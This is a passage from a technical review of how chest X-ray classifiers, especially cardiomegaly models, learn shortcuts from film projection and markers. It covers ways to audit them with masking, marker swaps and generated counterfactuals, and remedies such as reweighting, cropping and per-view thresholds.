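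Some of that information may come from the mask. The rectangle fits the lungs, so its proportions show how wide the chest is and how deeply the patient breathed in. The strip also shows the shoulders and any printed text, and a network might use these to estimate age as well as projection.

This result, like a probe's, shows what a network can learn. A network trained only on the border will use the border, but one trained on complete films might rely on the heart instead. To test whether that network relies on the border, the auditor has to leave its training films complete and mask only the test films.

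Sourget and colleagues did this too. For pleural effusion, the complete-film network had an AUROC of 0.86 with the lungs hidden and 0.47 with only the lungs visible. It did better without the lungs than with only the lungs for all five conditions. For cardiomegaly, this isn't in itself evidence of a shortcut, because the heart is still visible when the lungs are hidden and a sound model should do the same. The effusion result may also be legitimate, since the fluid collects around the lungs and may fall outside their outline. The pneumonia result is harder to explain without a shortcut. As the researchers enlarged the mask, the AUROC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the mask covered the whole film.

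Low scores on masked films are less informative, because the training images contained no large black shapes. The network's activations formed a separate cluster for each type of mask, so the unfamiliar masks could partly explain the 0.47. Comparing AP and PA films under the same mask reduces this problem, since the mask affects both. For the cardiomegaly question, an auditor would hide the rectangle on films with normal hearts and check whether the AP films still score higher than the PA films. If they do, the model uses something outside the rectangle, which could be a breathing tube rather than the projection.

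The same paper tested the networks on complete NIH films. For cardiomegaly, the AUROC was 0.72 for networks trained on complete PadChest films and 0.54 for those trained without the rectangle, so whatever the second group had learned from the border barely helped on the NIH films. However, networks trained with only the lungs blacked out also scored 0.54, although the heart was visible in their training images, so the switch from masked to complete films probably accounts for part of the drop.

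A radiology resident labelled 75 of the films. In the films with the lungs or the rectangle hidden, the resident found two of the 35 cases of the five conditions. One of the two was a cardiomegaly case with the heart still visible. The networks were therefore using information that a trained reader does not ordinarily use. The resident did not know the projection, and wrote about one film that the diagnosis "would be heavily dependent on whether it is AP or PA".

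The researchers used SHAP to find which parts of the image affected the score. SHAP hides many combinations of image patches and calculates each patch's share of the change in score. Both the heart and a pacemaker raised the cardiomegaly score. With the lungs hidden, patches at the edge of the film raised it for no apparent medical reason.

### Swapping markers and borders

Swapping a printed marker is a narrower intervention than hiding the heart because it leaves nearly all of the image unchanged. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee applied it to networks that detect COVID-19.

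One of their datasets combined 408 COVID-19 films, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with negative films from the NIH collection, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. They took one film from each group, swapped the markers that show the patient's left or right side, and recorded the change in the log-odds of COVID-19. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

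| Change to the film | Change in log-odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive film receives the marker from the negative film | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative film receives the marker from the positive film | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders and collarbones of a negative film moved to its top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

The last column follows from the p-values, which the researchers calculated as $(r+1)/(n+1)$, where $r$ is the number of random patches with a larger effect and $n$ is 1,000. A p-value of 0.005 means that four random patches had a larger effect.

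These effects are very large. A rise of 13.85 would take a film's score from 0.001 to 0.999. But the figures come from single examples, so they show that a marker can decide the diagnosis, not how often it does. The control compares the marker with other patches of the same film, and provides little evidence about other patients. The data were also close to a worst case. In the NIH collection, projection alone barely predicts cardiomegaly, so a marker should have a far smaller effect on a cardiomegaly model trained there.

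Of the three tests, the shoulder test comes closest to testing projection, because turning a patient around changes where the shoulders and collarbones appear on the film. DeGrave and colleagues had noticed that the shoulders sat at the upper border in the positive films and slightly lower in the negative ones. They attribute such differences to positioning and projection.

To adapt the swap to cardiomegaly, an auditor would pair a portable film with a standard PA film that has a similar cardiothoracic ratio, exchange the corners that hold the printed text, and repeat this over several hundred pairs. Adding the word PORTABLE to the PA film tests whether the word is enough to raise the score. Removing it from the portable film tests whether the score stays high without the word when the shoulder blades and tubes are still visible.

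Erasing one cue may have no effect even if the model uses the projection, because other cues can still reveal it. Zech and colleagues mapped the cues to the hospital system, and these were spread so widely that covering one would have changed little. The auditor should erase the cues separately and then together.

*DDxBasis* found a small AUROC gap of 0.046 associated with film rotation, which leaves black triangles in the corners of the image. The researchers filled the triangles to match the film's border, reducing them from 4.6 to 0.2 per cent of the image, but the gap remained, at 0.051. The classifier was evidently not using the corners, so the gap must have come from something else in those films.

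### Resizing the heart and pairing films

Suppose a patient has a PA film $P$ and an AP film $A$, taken a few hours apart. The auditor makes a third film, $A^*$, by shrinking the heart on the AP film until its cardiothoracic ratio matches the PA film. With $f$ for the model's log-odds, the difference between the real films splits into two parts:

$$f(A)-f(P)=\underbrace{\left[f(A)-f(A^*)\right]}_{\text{wider shadow}}+\underbrace{\left[f(A^*)-f(P)\right]}_{\text{rest of the film}}$$

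If the ratio is 0.48 on the PA film and 0.52 on the AP film, the shadow contributes 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 in the example above. Suppose a model that treats AP as a sign of illness adds another 1.6 for the projection, and a model that corrects for magnification subtracts 1.6.

| What the model does with the projection | AP minus PA | From the wider shadow | From the rest of the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | +1.6 | +1.6 | 0 |
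| Treats AP as a sign of illness | +3.2 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Corrects for magnification | 0 | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| Does both | +1.6 | +1.6 | 0 |

This split still can't distinguish a model that ignores the projection from one that corrects for it and also uses portability as evidence of illness, but editing the markers might. If the model uses the shoulder blades to make the correction and the word PORTABLE as evidence of illness, erasing the word would lower the score by 1.6.

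To resize the heart, the auditor outlines it, narrows it (by about 8 per cent in this example) and fills the exposed strip with texture from the neighbouring lung. The filled strip could itself change the score, so a reasonable control is to shrink the heart and then restore it to its original width, which leaves similar traces of processing without changing the cardiothoracic ratio. Resizing also can't undo some effects of posture, such as the heart tipping sideways.

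Paired films avoid artificial edits, but they must be chosen carefully. Fluid around the lungs can change within a day, and a patient who moves from a PA film to a portable one may have become sicker in between. A doctor may also order a PA film because the heart looked wide on the portable one. In those pairs, the heart shadow on the portable film would be unusually wide, so the auditor should include pairs taken in both orders and report the results for each order separately.

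The ideal films would resemble the research series by Park and colleagues, which has one PA film and three AP films of each patient. Given the average ratios in that series, a model that uses only the ratio should give the AP films higher log-odds than the PA film, by about 0.4 (sitting, same distance), 0.8 (sitting, 100 cm) and 1.6 (lying down, 100 cm). If the log-odds instead rose by 2 between the PA film and the sitting AP film taken at the same distance, the model would be responding to the AP view itself. Such a series would test only the anatomical signs of the projection, because these patients were not in intensive care and research films may not carry the word PORTABLE.

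### Generated changes reviewed by experts

Some signs of the projection, such as the position of the shoulder blades, are hard to edit by hand. A generative model can instead produce a counterfactual image, a copy of the film meant to differ in only one property. The auditor then has to check that nothing else changed.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a Google study that used a generator to look for cues nobody had named in advance. The researchers trained the generator to reproduce films so that a classifier gave the copies nearly the same scores as the originals. They moved thousands of the generator's internal settings up and down, one at a time, on 1,000 images. They kept settings that changed the classifier's prediction in a consistent direction and by more than 0.15 in enough of the images, usually about 10 per cent. A panel of clinicians,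 engineers and social scientists examined the before-and-after films and discussed what each setting represented.

For a classifier that separated normal from abnormal chest films, the panel discussed a larger left ventricle, a wider upper mediastinum and a change in exposure. They suspected that exposure was a sign of portable films, which vary more in quality. The paper contradicts itself about the direction of the exposure change. In the results, darker, overexposed films scored as more abnormal, but according to the abstract, the cue was underexposure. The panel's explanation fits either direction, because they note that portable films can be overexposed or underexposed. It is therefore hard to disprove without sorting real films by view.

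The panel's reasoning about the mediastinum is more useful for cardiomegaly. The panel knew that portable films can exaggerate the width of the mediastinum, but thought this an unlikely explanation because magnification should have widened the heart too, and the heart had not expanded. They also described the enlargement of the left ventricle as focal, which by the same logic points to heart disease more than to the AP beam. An auditor could apply this check to a cardiomegaly model by looking at whether the generated change affects one border of the heart or enlarges the whole central shadow.

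The panel also discussed portable films when reviewing a classifier that predicted race. Raising the collarbones, which tend to sit higher on portable AP films, lowered the score for Black race. The panel had expected the opposite, because Black patients in the United States are more often in hospital. Their explanation was that AP films were more common among white patients in this dataset (75.9 per cent) than among Black patients (68.9 per cent). This is plausible, but the panel proposed it as a hypothesis after seeing the result.

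The researchers caution that their method was not designed to establish causes. An edit shows that the classifier's score responds to the altered pixels, but not what the alteration represents or why it accompanies the label in the training data.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) tests reliance on the view more directly, by generating a copy of each test film in the other view. The researchers trained classifiers for pleural effusion with ten strengths of association between view and disease. They compared each classifier's predictions on the original film, the generated copy and a control image altered at random without a generator. They report that this comparison let them detect shortcuts that they could not see from accuracy.

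Changing the view from PA to AP is harder to interpret for cardiomegaly than for effusion, because a realistic AP copy of a PA film should have a wider heart shadow. The cardiomegaly score should therefore rise even if the model ignores every other sign of the projection. As with real pairs, the auditor would have to measure the cardiothoracic ratio on both versions and resize the heart.

### RoentMod

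Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built *RoentMod*, a tool that adds diseases to real films from text instructions. It uses RoentGen, an image generator trained on films from the Boston collection. This kind of image-to-image editing partly covers a film in random noise, then removes the noise in steps guided by a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". Enough of the original film remains to preserve the patient's general anatomy while the generator adds the finding.

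A radiologist and a radiology resident each rated 400 edited films without knowing the prompts. They judged 745 of the 800 (93 per cent) realistic. The tool added cardiomegaly in 92 per cent of cases where the prompt called for it, and succeeded in 89 to 99 per cent of cases for edema, effusion, pneumonia, hernia and lung mass. The readers saw no unedited films, which the researchers acknowledge may have made the ratings optimistic.

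The researchers then took films with no reported abnormality, made six copies of each with one of those findings added, and ran them through four models. If a model's pneumonia score rises when the only change is an added lung mass, the model may be using one disease as a proxy for another. They measured the change in percentile, which is how far a score moved up the ranking of scores.

| Model | Effect of adding an unrelated finding |
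|---|---|
| TorchXRayVision network trained on several collections | Mass, effusion, cardiomegaly or edema strongly changed all other scores |
| TorchXRayVision network trained on NIH films | Smaller changes |
| ElixrB, a foundation model | Strong changes for every finding; pneumonia and edema scores rose by 58 to 75 percentile points |
| Ark+, a foundation model | Smallest changes overall, but a lung mass raised the other scores by 20 to 58 points |

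Both foundation models, which their developers train on broad data for many tasks, also tended to detect edema whatever the researchers had added.

The readers' other ratings weaken this evidence, especially for cardiomegaly. The readers saw an enlarged heart on 92 per cent of the films meant to show edema, which is medically reasonable. But they also saw one on 35 to 50 per cent of the films for each of the other findings, including hernia and lung mass, so a cardiomegaly score that rises after such an edit may be correct.

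Suppose an accurate model gives normal hearts a cardiomegaly score of 0.1 and enlarged hearts a score of 0.8. If an edit meant to add a lung mass to X-rays showing normal hearts also enlarges 40 per cent of the hearts, the average score rises from 0.10 to 0.38, even though the model has used no shortcut.

The likely cause is that the generator learned from hospital films in which serious findings occur together, so it may have learned the correlation the auditor wants to test. The same could happen with projection. A prompt for edema might add a tube, raise the collarbones or widen the whole chest, because patients with edema often have portable films. Running a view classifier on the films before and after editing would help detect such changes.

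The rate of 35 to 50 per cent is itself uncertain because, without unedited films for comparison, nobody knows how many of the original hearts these two readers would have called enlarged. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cardiomegaly appeared more often than it should, and suggest editing only a chosen region of the film. They also warn that edits may contain changes too subtle for readers to see. For a test of cardiomegaly, an auditor should at least measure the heart's width before and after each edit, and discard edits that changed it by accident.

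### Reporting the size of an effect

An auditor should report the mean change in log-odds, the share of decisions that flipped in each direction, and the same figures for a control edit, because each can mislead on its own.

If an edit gives standard films every sign of a portable one without changing the heart, the model that adds 1.56 to the log-odds of a portable film will raise their log-odds by 1.56 on average. But the number of decisions that flip depends on how many films lie near the threshold.

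| Standard films | Flagged before the edit | Flagged after the edit | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cardiomegaly, threshold 0.3 | 48% | 77% | 29% |
| Without cardiomegaly, threshold 0.3 | 2% | 10% | 8% |
| Without cardiomegaly, threshold 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 4% |

A flip rate for all films would depend heavily on how many had cardiomegaly, so the auditor should report the rate separately for films with and without it, again at the hospital's own threshold. The auditor should also count flips in each direction separately, because an edit that raises half the scores and lowers the other half can change many diagnoses even if its mean effect is zero.

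The control should disturb the film as much as the real edit does without changing the property under test. For a printed marker, the control could be a neutral word of the same size and brightness. For a mask, it could be a black rectangle of equal area elsewhere on the film. If a generator changes the view, the control could be a copy that the same generator has rebuilt in the original view. If adding PORTABLE changes the model's prediction to positive on 60 of 1,000 healthy films and adding a neutral word does so on 45, the net effect of PORTABLE is 15 films per 1,000.

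## Reducing a model's reliance on the projection

A cardiomegaly model may depend on the projection because bedside patients are sicker, because the AP beam widens the heart's shadow, or because portable films show printed words and tubes. Addressing one of these causes can leave the others in place. For example, cropping out the word PORTABLE does not correct for magnification, which needs a separate remedy such as a higher size threshold for AP films.

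| Remedy | What it weakens | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Train on PA films only | Any learned link between AP films and disease | Bedside patients without a usable model |
| Weight films by view and label | The association between view and disease | Tubes and leads on the sickest AP patients |
| Crop the film | Printed text and side markers | Magnification, shoulder blades, tubes |
| Train only the last layer | Learning of new shortcuts | Shortcuts from earlier training |
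| Measure the cardiothoracic ratio | Every cue except two widths | The ratio's weak link to heart size |
| Set a threshold for each view | Unequal error rates | The order of films within a view |

### Training on PA films only

The simplest remedy is to discard the AP films. To avoid confounding by projection, Kabak, Baran and Çil (2026), in *Application of deep learning methods in the classification of normal and pneumonia*, excluded bedside and other AP films from a hospital in Mardin, Turkey, and kept 500 upright PA films, one per patient. The best of their four networks had an AUROC of 0.92 for pneumonia, but this figure is rough because the test set had only 75 films. They also report an accuracy of 87.1 per cent, which does not correspond to a whole number of films out of 75.

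A network trained without AP films cannot learn to associate them with disease, but it can still learn other traces of how a film was made. Rafferty and colleagues trained a network to recognise which dataset a film came from, and it succeeded on PA films alone.

The restriction would remove a large share of the films in the public collections. By Kim and colleagues' count, about 91,000 of the 230,697 frontal films from Boston would remain. In CheXpert, about 15 per cent would remain.

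The hospital would also be unable to use the model at the bedside. A network that has learned normal heart size only from PA films will tend to mistake the magnified hearts on AP films for enlarged ones, so the software would have to detect and reject those films. Kabak and colleagues recommend a separate test on bedside films to measure how much performance drops.

### Weighting films by view and label

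A developer who wants to keep the AP films can weight each film's loss so that cardiomegaly is equally common in both views. Kabak and colleagues used weights to balance pneumonia against normal films, dividing the total number of films by the number of classes times the size of the film's class. To balance disease across views, the weight for a film with view $v$ and label $y$ is

$$w_{v,y} = \frac{n_v\,n_y}{N\,n_{v,y}}$$

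where $n_v$ is the number of films with that view, $n_y$ the number with that label, $n_{v,y}$ the number with both, and $N$ the total. The weight is the number of films that would have both if view and disease were unrelated, divided by the number that actually do.

The table applies this to the earlier collection of 10,000 AP and 10,000 PA films.

| Films | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
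| AP with cardiomegaly | 2,000 | 0.75 | 1,500 |
| AP without | 8,000 | 1.06 | 8,500 |
| PA with cardiomegaly | 1,000 | 1.50 | 1,500 |
| PA without | 9,000 | 0.94 | 8,500 |

After weighting, the rate is 15 per cent in both views, and the projection term in the earlier log-odds formula is zero. The borderline heart that scored 0.50 on an AP film and 0.31 on a PA film would score 0.41 on both. The heart term is unchanged, so the network can still learn that the same cardiothoracic ratio is weaker evidence on an AP film.

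Most evidence for balancing comes from studies that selected films instead of weighting them, such as the experiment by Zech and colleagues in which equal pneumonia rates closed the gap between internal and external results. But selection wastes data. Equalising the rates in the example by discarding healthy PA films would remove 5,000 films, a quarter of the collection.

Weights work badly when one of the four groups is nearly empty. In Zech's most extreme set, only ten pneumonia patients came from the low-rate hospital, so each would get a weight of 50. A large network could memorise those ten films. In the PadChest experiment in *Stable but Wrong*, weights could not have helped, because the training set had no PA films with cardiomegaly.

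Weighting by view does not remove differences among AP films. If breathing tubes are more common on AP films with cardiomegaly than on those without it, the network can still use them to predict the label. When data come from several hospitals, the developer should treat each combination of hospital and view as a separate category, although this makes the groups smaller. Otherwise, the network can still gain by recognising the hospital.

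The weighted scores describe an artificial population in which both views have the same disease rate. A hospital that wants accurate probabilities for its own patients has to add the local rates back in a separate step.

### Cropping and other preprocessing

Cropping or masking can remove the word PORTABLE from the network's input. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) compared three kinds of preprocessing, though their aim was to suppress information about race, not projection. They trained DenseNet121 networks on frontal films from the Boston collection, with one film per patient, and tested them on other Boston films and on CheXpert.

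One method blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Another cropped the film to a rectangle around the lungs. The last, CLAHE, adjusted contrast separately in small tiles of the image. To measure how strongly each network encoded race, the researchers froze it and trained a new output to predict race from its features.

| Preprocessing | Race AUROC, Boston | Race AUROC, CheXpert | Diagnostic AUROC, Boston | Diagnostic AUROC, CheXpert |
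|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Lung mask | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Lung crop | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce racial shortcut learning without harming diagnosis. Their evidence that it doesn't harm diagnosis is stronger than their evidence that it reduces shortcut learning. Cropping lowered the race AUROC by 0.03 on CheXpert and not at all in Boston. The average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but rose slightly in Boston, from 0.033 to 0.035. The race AUROC measures what a network encodes, which may differ from what it uses. The researchers note that their baseline already included several precautions against bias, so preprocessing might make more difference to a cruder model.

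For cardiomegaly, a lung crop would remove text in the corners and much of the shoulders. It would not correct the magnification, because the heart's share of the cropped image roughly equals the cardiothoracic ratio. A lung mask is riskier because its inner edge follows the border of the heart, and it reduced the networks' accuracy on CheXpert more than the crop did.

A developer can also leave the markers in and train on edited copies that carry them regardless of the diagnosis.

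### Limiting what the network can learn

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, deliberately skewed training data and then tried to reduce the effect of the skew. They trained networks to diagnose congestive heart failure on X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a large hospital. In each training set, one attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. For example, every patient with heart failure was at least 63 and every other patient was younger. The test set of 111 patients had no such correlation.

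Their remedy was transfer learning, which applies what a network has learned on one task to another. They first trained the network on the Boston and Stanford collections, then trained it to diagnose pneumonia from the hospital's own films, in a set where pneumonia was unrelated to the attribute. Finally, they froze everything except the last layer, which has about a thousand weights, and trained that layer on the skewed heart failure films. The last layer can only recombine features the network already has, so it is less able to pick up a new shortcut.

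The table gives the AUROC for heart failure with each skewed attribute.

| Training | Age | Sex | Body mass index | Race | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers on the skewed films | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Boston and Stanford first, then all layers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Boston and Stanford first, then last layer only | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
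| The same, with the pneumonia stage in between | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Transfer learning helped with every attribute but did not remove the shortcut. With the data skewed by sex, the ordinarily trained network's heart failure score predicted the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.92. Transfer learning lowered this to 0.84, still well above the roughly 0.5 expected from a score unrelated to sex. Balanced data worked better than transfer learning. Networks trained on a similar number of films in which sex and heart failure were unrelated reached an AUROC of 0.81 for heart failure, compared with 0.73 for transfer learning. All these figures have wide intervals because the test set was small.

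Jabbour and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to an acquisition shortcut. They blurred the films with one of two filters, depending on the diagnosis, without changing which patients were in the training set. When the two filters were hard to tell apart, transfer learning did as well as balanced training, with an AUROC of 0.82. When a network could distinguish them almost perfectly, ordinary training gave 0.53 and transfer learning 0.69, so transfer learning recovered only a little over half of the loss. The second result is more relevant here because networks recognise the projection easily. The paper also reports how well each network's score predicted the filter, but the row for ordinary training repeats another row exactly and is probably a misprint.

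The method depends on the choice of the earlier task. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers made pneumonia strongly correlated with an easily or moderately detectable filter. Pneumonia could therefore be a poor choice for reducing reliance on projection unless the developer balances it by view. Pneumonia often appears as consolidation, which was much more strongly associated with AP films than cardiomegaly was in the NIH collection.

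### Showing the network where the disease is

Radiologists can draw a box around each abnormality, so the network learns where the disease is as well as whether it is present. For *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021), Luo, Chen and colleagues collected 34,501 films with both boxes and ordinary labels for nine conditions. They trained a DenseNet121 on the labels and a detection network on the boxes, then compared the two on 2,922 films from the same source and on films from other hospitals.

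With the full training set, the networks did not differ significantly on films from the same source. On 24,536 PadChest films, the boxes raised the AUROC for fracture from 0.55 to 0.78 and for nodules from 0.66 to 0.78. For cardiomegaly, both networks scored 0.91. Ordinary labels may be enough for the heart because it is large and always in roughly the same place, while a rib fracture is small and could be anywhere. The AUROCs pool AP and PA films, so either network could still have used the projection.

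The localisation results probably greatly understate how well the ordinary network finds the heart. It scored 0.08 out of 1 for locating enlarged hearts in NIH films, while the network trained on boxes scored 0.79. A predicted region counted as correct only if it closely overlapped the radiologist's box. In the published examples, the ordinary network's heatmap covered only the left side of the heart, so it would fail this test despite highlighting the correct organ.

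The two networks also differed in more than the use of boxes. The detection network had a different architecture and used images of 768 by 768 pixels instead of 512 by 512, and the higher resolution could itself help with small lesions. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the detection network probably still learned some shortcuts. For cardiomegaly, the evidence gives little reason to pay radiologists to draw thousands of boxes, especially since a box around a magnified heart is as misleading as the film.

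### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so poor results on a small group barely affect it. Group-robust training minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L_i(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $L_i$ is the loss on film $i$, and the groups $g$ are the four combinations of view and label. In practice, the training program keeps a weight for each group and increases it while that group's loss is high.

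If a model scores the borderline heart 0.50 on AP films and 0.31 on PA films, its loss is 0.69 on AP films with or without cardiomegaly, 0.37 on PA films without it and 1.18 on PA films with it. Group-robust training would therefore concentrate on enlarged hearts in PA films, which a projection shortcut tends to miss. If the collection contained only borderline hearts, the best solution would be to score every film 0.50, for a loss of 0.69 in every group.

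That solution no longer uses the projection, but it doesn't account for how common the disease is. Only 31 per cent of those PA patients have cardiomegaly, so a score of 0.50 is too high to be their probability of disease. The developer would have to recalibrate the scores before a clinician could read them as probabilities.

Group-robust training can also put more weight on a group whose loss is high because its films are blurred or its labels are wrong, and the extra weight won't correct either fault. As with fixed weights, a network can memorise a small group, so the developer should track each group's loss on films outside the training set. It is an open question whether the method would reduce a cardiomegaly model's reliance on projection without making it less accurate.

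### Measuring the heart directly

A program can outline the heart and the chest, calculate the cardiothoracic ratio from their widths and compare it with a threshold. The calculation doesn't use the word PORTABLE, and a radiologist can check both widths on the film.

In *CXReasonAgent*, Lee, Yoon and Choi (2026) built a system of this kind. Its language model never sees the film and instead calls tools that measure it using fixed geometric rules. The system can also return a copy of the film with the measured widths drawn on it. In one example, the tool measured a ratio of 0.42, which is normal, while the vision-language model MedGemma estimated about 0.6 and diagnosed cardiomegaly. Manual review supported the tools' output in 1,198 of 1,200 cases across 12 diagnostic tasks. This is good evidence that the tools measure what they are meant to measure, but it doesn't show that a heart with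 a high ratio is really enlarged.

The threshold has to allow for magnification. A hospital might use 0.50 for PA films and 0.55 for AP films. Comparisons of the two give 0.55 some support, but only for patients lying flat. The average rises in the 2010 series by Park and colleagues would put the AP threshold at 0.51 for patients sitting at the same source distance, 0.52 for patients sitting at 100 cm and 0.54 for patients lying down at 100 cm. The 1980 study of healthy adults lying down implies 0.55 to 0.56. None of these studies compared an AP threshold with heart size on MRI or ultrasound.

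The next table shows the effect of using an allowance that does not match the patient's position. It uses the earlier assumption that the ratio on PA films averages 0.44 for normal hearts and 0.54 for enlarged ones, with a standard deviation of 0.04.

| Films | Rise in ratio | Threshold | Enlarged hearts found | False alarms among normal hearts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | None | 0.50 | 84% | 7% |
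| AP, lying | 0.05 | 0.50 | 99% | 40% |
| AP, lying | 0.05 | 0.55 | 84% | 7% |
| AP, sitting | 0.02 | 0.55 | 60% | 1% |

A single threshold of 0.50 would wrongly flag 40 per cent of normal hearts as enlarged in patients lying down. But a threshold of 0.55 for every AP film would miss 40 per cent of enlarged hearts in patients sitting up. A hospital that records posture and source distance could adjust the threshold for both.

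Breathing out also raised the ratio, by 0.045 in the CT study by Tomita and colleagues, which is almost all of the 0.05 allowance. CXReasonAgent can check whether the patient breathed in deeply enough by counting the ribs visible above the diaphragm, so a similar program could mark the ratio as unreliable when the count is low.

Even a perfect allowance would not correct the errors that the ratio makes on PA films, where it missed nearly half of the enlarged left ventricles in the MRI comparison by Simkus and colleagues. On bedside films, fluid and collapsed lung can also hide the heart border that the program has to outline.

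### Setting a threshold for each view

A hospital that cannot retrain its model can still set different thresholds for AP and PA films. In the earlier test set of portable and standard films, the model that used the projection found 77 per cent of cases on portable films but only 48 per cent on standard ones, with a single threshold of 0.3. With thresholds of 0.43 for portable films and 0.14 for standard films, it would find 67 per cent of cases and have a false positive rate of 6 per cent in both groups, the same as the model that used only the heart.

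This works perfectly in the example because the model adds the same amount to the log-odds of every portable film. If a real model responds to tubes, it will add more for some portable patients than for others. No threshold can correct that, since a threshold does not change the order of films within a view.

The same difficulty arises when one view is harder to read. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* explains that separate thresholds can equalise both kinds of error only where the groups' curves of sensitivity against false positive rate cross. Otherwise, a hospital would have to deliberately worsen one group's results. The paper discusses thresholds for different races, sexes and ages, and warns that small groups give unreliable thresholds and that the number of thresholds grows quickly as attributes combine. Projection is easier to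 handle because it has only two main categories, which the equipment can record.

Using a separate threshold for each view may also reduce differences between groups of patients. The same paper measures the underdiagnosis rate, which is the share of patients with a finding whom a model wrongly labels as having none. In the Boston data, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes.

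A 2024 paper by Lotter in *Nature Communications* links such gaps to how hospitals take the X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen cite it as finding that technical factors such as the view contribute heavily to a network's ability to recognise race. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of X-rays in words, summarises Lotter's account, in which acquisition factors make some racial groups' X-rays appear less abnormal, and a model can learn this as a shortcut and overlook disease.

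The gap that the view alone could create depends on how much the share of AP films differs between groups. In the dataset that the Google panel discussed, the AP share was seven percentage points higher for white patients than for Black patients. If the same shares held among patients with cardiomegaly, and AP and PA films had the single-threshold sensitivities above, the model would find 70 per cent of cases in white patients and 68 per cent in Black patients. Separate thresholds for each view would close that gap without anyone recording the patient's race. But two points is small, so a large gap would need other causes as well. Sutariya and Petersen also cite work by Glocker and colleagues in which the disparities tended to disappear after adjustment for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

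*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) traces such differences to the use of one decision threshold for all groups. If that is right, a hospital could reduce them without changing the network.

### Telling the model the view

A developer can also give the network the view as an extra input. This could help the network correct for magnification, especially if cropping has removed other signs of the projection. But the view is also a proxy for illness, and this input supplies it without error.

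A simple model that uses only the cardiothoracic ratio $r$ and the view shows how the two uses combine:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 r + \beta_2\,\text{AP}$$

With the averages in the last table and a rise of 0.05 on AP films, the correct $\beta_1$ is 0.10/0.04², or 62.5. To cancel the magnification, $\beta_2$ should be −62.5 × 0.05, or −3.13. If 20 per cent of AP patients and 10 per cent of PA patients have cardiomegaly, the higher disease rate adds 0.81 to $\beta_2$. Training would therefore give a $\beta_2$ of about −2.31. A developer who saw a negative coefficient might conclude that the model used the view only to correct for magnification, but its use of the view as a proxy for disease would have cancelled about a quarter of that correction.

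Weighting the training films by view and label removes the 0.81 and leaves −3.13, so the two remedies work well together. This requires labels that reflect the heart's true size. If the labels come from radiologists who do not discount magnification, or from a ratio cutoff of 0.50 applied to both views, training on them will not teach the model to correct for magnification.

In a deep network, no single coefficient shows the effect of the added view input, but an auditor can test this by switching that input from AP to PA, leaving the image unchanged, and recording how the score changes. The test measures only the effect of the added input, because the network can still infer the projection from the image.

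### What to try first

Correcting the view labels and setting separate thresholds for AP and PA films is a sensible first step, because it needs no retraining and is easy to reverse. If the only task is to detect an enlarged heart, the next option to try is a measured cardiothoracic ratio, adjusted for posture. The ratio may replace the classifier or serve as a check on it when the two disagree.

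If the developer can retrain the model, the next step is to weight the training films by view and label and crop out printed text. Giving the model the view as an input is reasonable once the weights are in place. Training only the last layer is worth trying when the training set has too few PA films with cardiomegaly to balance, as long as the earlier task is balanced by view. Group-robust training suits a model that still misses many cases of cardiomegaly on PA films after weighting. Boxes come last for cardiomegaly because of their cost. A PA-only model is sensible for an outpatient clinic that takes no bedside films, but not for a hospital ward.

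The developer should change one thing at a time and repeat the same tests on the same films, including sensitivity and false positive rate in each view at the new thresholds. The within-view AUROC should not fall, since a drop would mean the model had become worse at ranking enlarged hearts above normal ones. Adding portable markers to a PA film should now change the score no more than a neutral control edit does, while shrinking the heart should still lower it. If neither the markers nor the smaller heart changes the score, the remedy has removed information about the heart along with the shortcut.

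A remedy that works at one hospital needs testing at the next, where machines, patient posture and disease rates may differ. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, the researcher Haoran Zhang advises hospitals with enough data to train models on that data. A hospital with less data can still check its thresholds on a few hundred recent films from each view, and should repeat the check whenever it replaces its mobile machines or changes who gets a bedside film.
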